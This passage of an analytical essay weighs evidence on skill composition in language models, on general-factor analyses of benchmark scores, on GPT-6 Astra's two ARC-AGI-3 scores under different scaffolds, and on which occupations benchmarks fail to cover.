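A model trained on recorded workflows could also learn to do tasks that aren't in them, if it can recombine what it learns. Sanjeev Arora and Anirudh Goyal give a theoretical reason to expect this in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023). They assume that each piece of text draws on a few random skills, and that larger models predict text better at the rate measured in earlier experiments. Under these assumptions, a model about ten times larger can combine twice as many skills with the same success.

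A simplified version of the reasoning uses the same arithmetic as $p^n$. If a model fails at each skill 2% of the time, it gets a combination of five skills right about 90% of the time. If its error rate halves, it gets a combination of ten right about as often. Getting better at the separate skills makes the model better at every combination of them, so it doesn't need to see each combination in training.

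*Skill-Mix* (2023), by Dingli Yu and colleagues including Arora and Goyal, tests this idea. A program picks several skills at random from a list of about a hundred, such as metaphor, red herring and self-serving bias, and asks a model to use all of them in a few sentences on a random topic. There are about 75 million ways to choose five skills from a hundred, so a model can't have seen most of these combinations on a given topic. GPT-4 did reasonably well with five skills, and the researchers calculated that it must have been combining skills in ways it hadn't seen in training.

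A follow-up, *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (Zhao, Kaur and colleagues, 2024), comes closer to answering the objection about recorded workflows. The researchers trained two fairly small models on texts that combined two or three skills. The models then got better at combining four or five, and at combining skills left out of the training texts.

Writing a short paragraph is still very different from doing a chain of work, because no skill in the paragraph uses the result of another and the request lists every skill the model needs. In AgentCoMa, models had to recognise which steps a problem needed, and they often failed to combine just two easy ones.

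Other researchers have looked for general ability in the correlations between test scores. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this with a single factor, *g*. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac (2024) found a strong general factor in the scores of 591 language models on 12 tests, but left open whether it reflects intelligence or merely achievement. Ryan Burnell and colleagues (2023) analysed the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks and concluded that three factors, for reasoning, comprehension and basic language modelling, described them better than one.

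Even a strong common factor would be weak evidence of general ability in any one model. Suppose ten companies each build a thousand unconnected specialists, and some companies spend more than others. The companies that spend more will have better specialists in accounting, nursing and everything else, so their scores would produce a large common factor even though no two specialists share any ability. The factor would reflect differences between developers that affect many scores at once. Progress can also be uneven within one model. GPT-6 Astra's pass rate in DAYJOB was nearly twice as high in finance as in healthcare. Experiments that train a model on one thing and test it on another, like Zhao and colleagues', are better evidence of transfer than correlations between scores.

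### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

ARC-AGI-3, the latest ARC test, puts a system in situations that nobody could have recorded for it. It consists of turn-based games on a screen, with no instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules, guess the goal, and then plan how to reach it. Long chains of tasks require similar abilities. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the foundation first tried the games on about 500 members of the public, who between them could solve every one. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who finished.

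When OpenAI released Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize published two scores for it, 62.7% with the standard scaffold and 99.9% with another called the Provider Adapter. In the standard scaffold, a model carries forward only the notes it writes for itself. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. With reasoning switched off, Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter, far above its best score in the standard scaffold.

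Both scores are legitimate, but they measure different things. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises a widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol, because the 7.8% came from the standard scaffold. The like-for-like comparison is Astra's 62.7% with 7.8%. OpenAI had also run GPT-5.6 Sol with retained reasoning and condensed context in July, and got 38.3%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra was therefore a very large improvement with either kind of scaffold.

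For premise D the higher score is probably more relevant, since an employee doesn't lose her train of thought after every action. But the scaffold must not contain the solution. According to The Decoder, Chollet's rule bars scaffolds with knowledge of the benchmark but allows general settings available to every customer. The Provider Adapter seems to meet this rule. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* objects that rival developers can't use it. That is a fair complaint about a ranking of companies, but it matters less to whether Astra can learn. TNW reports that Nvidia built a scaffold in which Claude Opus 5 went from 30.2% to clearing every level. If Nvidia designed it around the games, some of the credit belongs to its engineers, as it would if a separate agent were engineered for each occupation.

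Astra also learned quickly, using fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels in the Provider Adapter. By the foundation's definition of AGI, which is about learning as efficiently as a person, this is the most impressive part of the result. But the action count covers only the experience a system gets inside a game. It leaves out what the system learned in training, including any practice on similar games, and Chollet's formula includes that in the denominator too.

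OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters at the launch that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Asked whether the company was formally declaring AGI, he called the term a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). Three days later, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote that AGI had arrived.

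ARC Prize itself doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. It said at the test's launch that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, while the real world is complex and open-ended. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the model impressive but expected many problems on open-ended work. According to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada*, he later estimated that it might meet one or two of the ten criteria he had drawn up with the policy researcher Miles Brundage.

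Results on actual work support the sceptics. Astra succeeded on only about a fifth of the projects in the Remote Labor Index and did worse than its predecessor on Artificial Analysis's version of GDPval. Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* points out that OpenAI left its own GDPval test out of the launch materials. OpenAI therefore declared an AGI era without presenting the evidence closest to its own definition, although the omission proves nothing about the model.

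Astra is therefore nearly the opposite of the thousand specialists. It can learn an unfamiliar game faster than most people, but it fails most freelance projects. A system can go a long way toward meeting Chollet's definition while falling well short of OpenAI's, or the reverse. Helen Toner (2026), who works on AI policy, thinks the term AGI stopped being useful as early as 2022, when ChatGPT was clearly general in some sense but below human level in most ways. For premise D, it is enough to say which definition is in use.

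### Jobs that the tests leave out

Nobody can yet properly apply even OpenAI's definition, because so much work has no test. Wang and colleagues compared 43 benchmarks, containing 72,342 tasks, with 1,016 US occupations. They arranged the work in a tree, from job families to occupations to single tasks, and used a language model to place the benchmark tasks on it. The benchmarks covered 56.5% of the branches. That figure overstates coverage, because a branch counts as covered if it has one matching task. The number of tasks also overstates their variety, because three benchmarks supply about two-thirds of them.

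Management is almost absent from the benchmarks. Wang and colleagues estimate that legal work is 70% digital and architecture and engineering 71%, but the two fields made up 0.3% and 0.7% of the benchmark examples. Wang and colleagues suggest that researchers choose work that is easy to describe in a prompt and easy to mark. If so, the gaps aren't random, and success on the tested jobs is a poor guide to performance on the untested ones, where a good result is often harder to define.

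The same analysis sorts the tasks by skill, and the benchmarks reach 85.4% of the skill branches. But they concentrate on getting information and working with computers, which account for about 5% of employment when weighted by their importance in each job. They rarely test interacting with other people, which is part of nearly every occupation. A system could therefore do well on most of these benchmarks while giving almost no evidence that it can calm an angry customer or persuade a colleague to change a plan.

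Only two of the 43 benchmarks are classed as physical work, and one of those is a simulation of household activities. Together they contain 490 tasks, or 0.7% of the total. Wang and colleagues find computer use in 743 of the 1,016 occupations and none in the other 273.

Whether this matters to premise D again depends on the definition. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave out motor skills because they want to measure the mind, not the quality of its sensors and motors. *Levels of AGI* covers only non-physical tasks, according to the copy of its scheme in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024). Both choices make sense, because a person who loses the use of her hands doesn't become less intelligent. But OpenAI's definition counts all economically valuable work, much of which is physical.

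Physical work also requires abilities that office work doesn't. A plumber traces a leak by feeling for damp and listening to a pipe, judges how much force an old joint will take, and can't undo a cut. A language model that could pass every written exam in plumbing might plan the repair correctly but fail to detect, once the wall was open, that the pipe wasn't the one in the plan.
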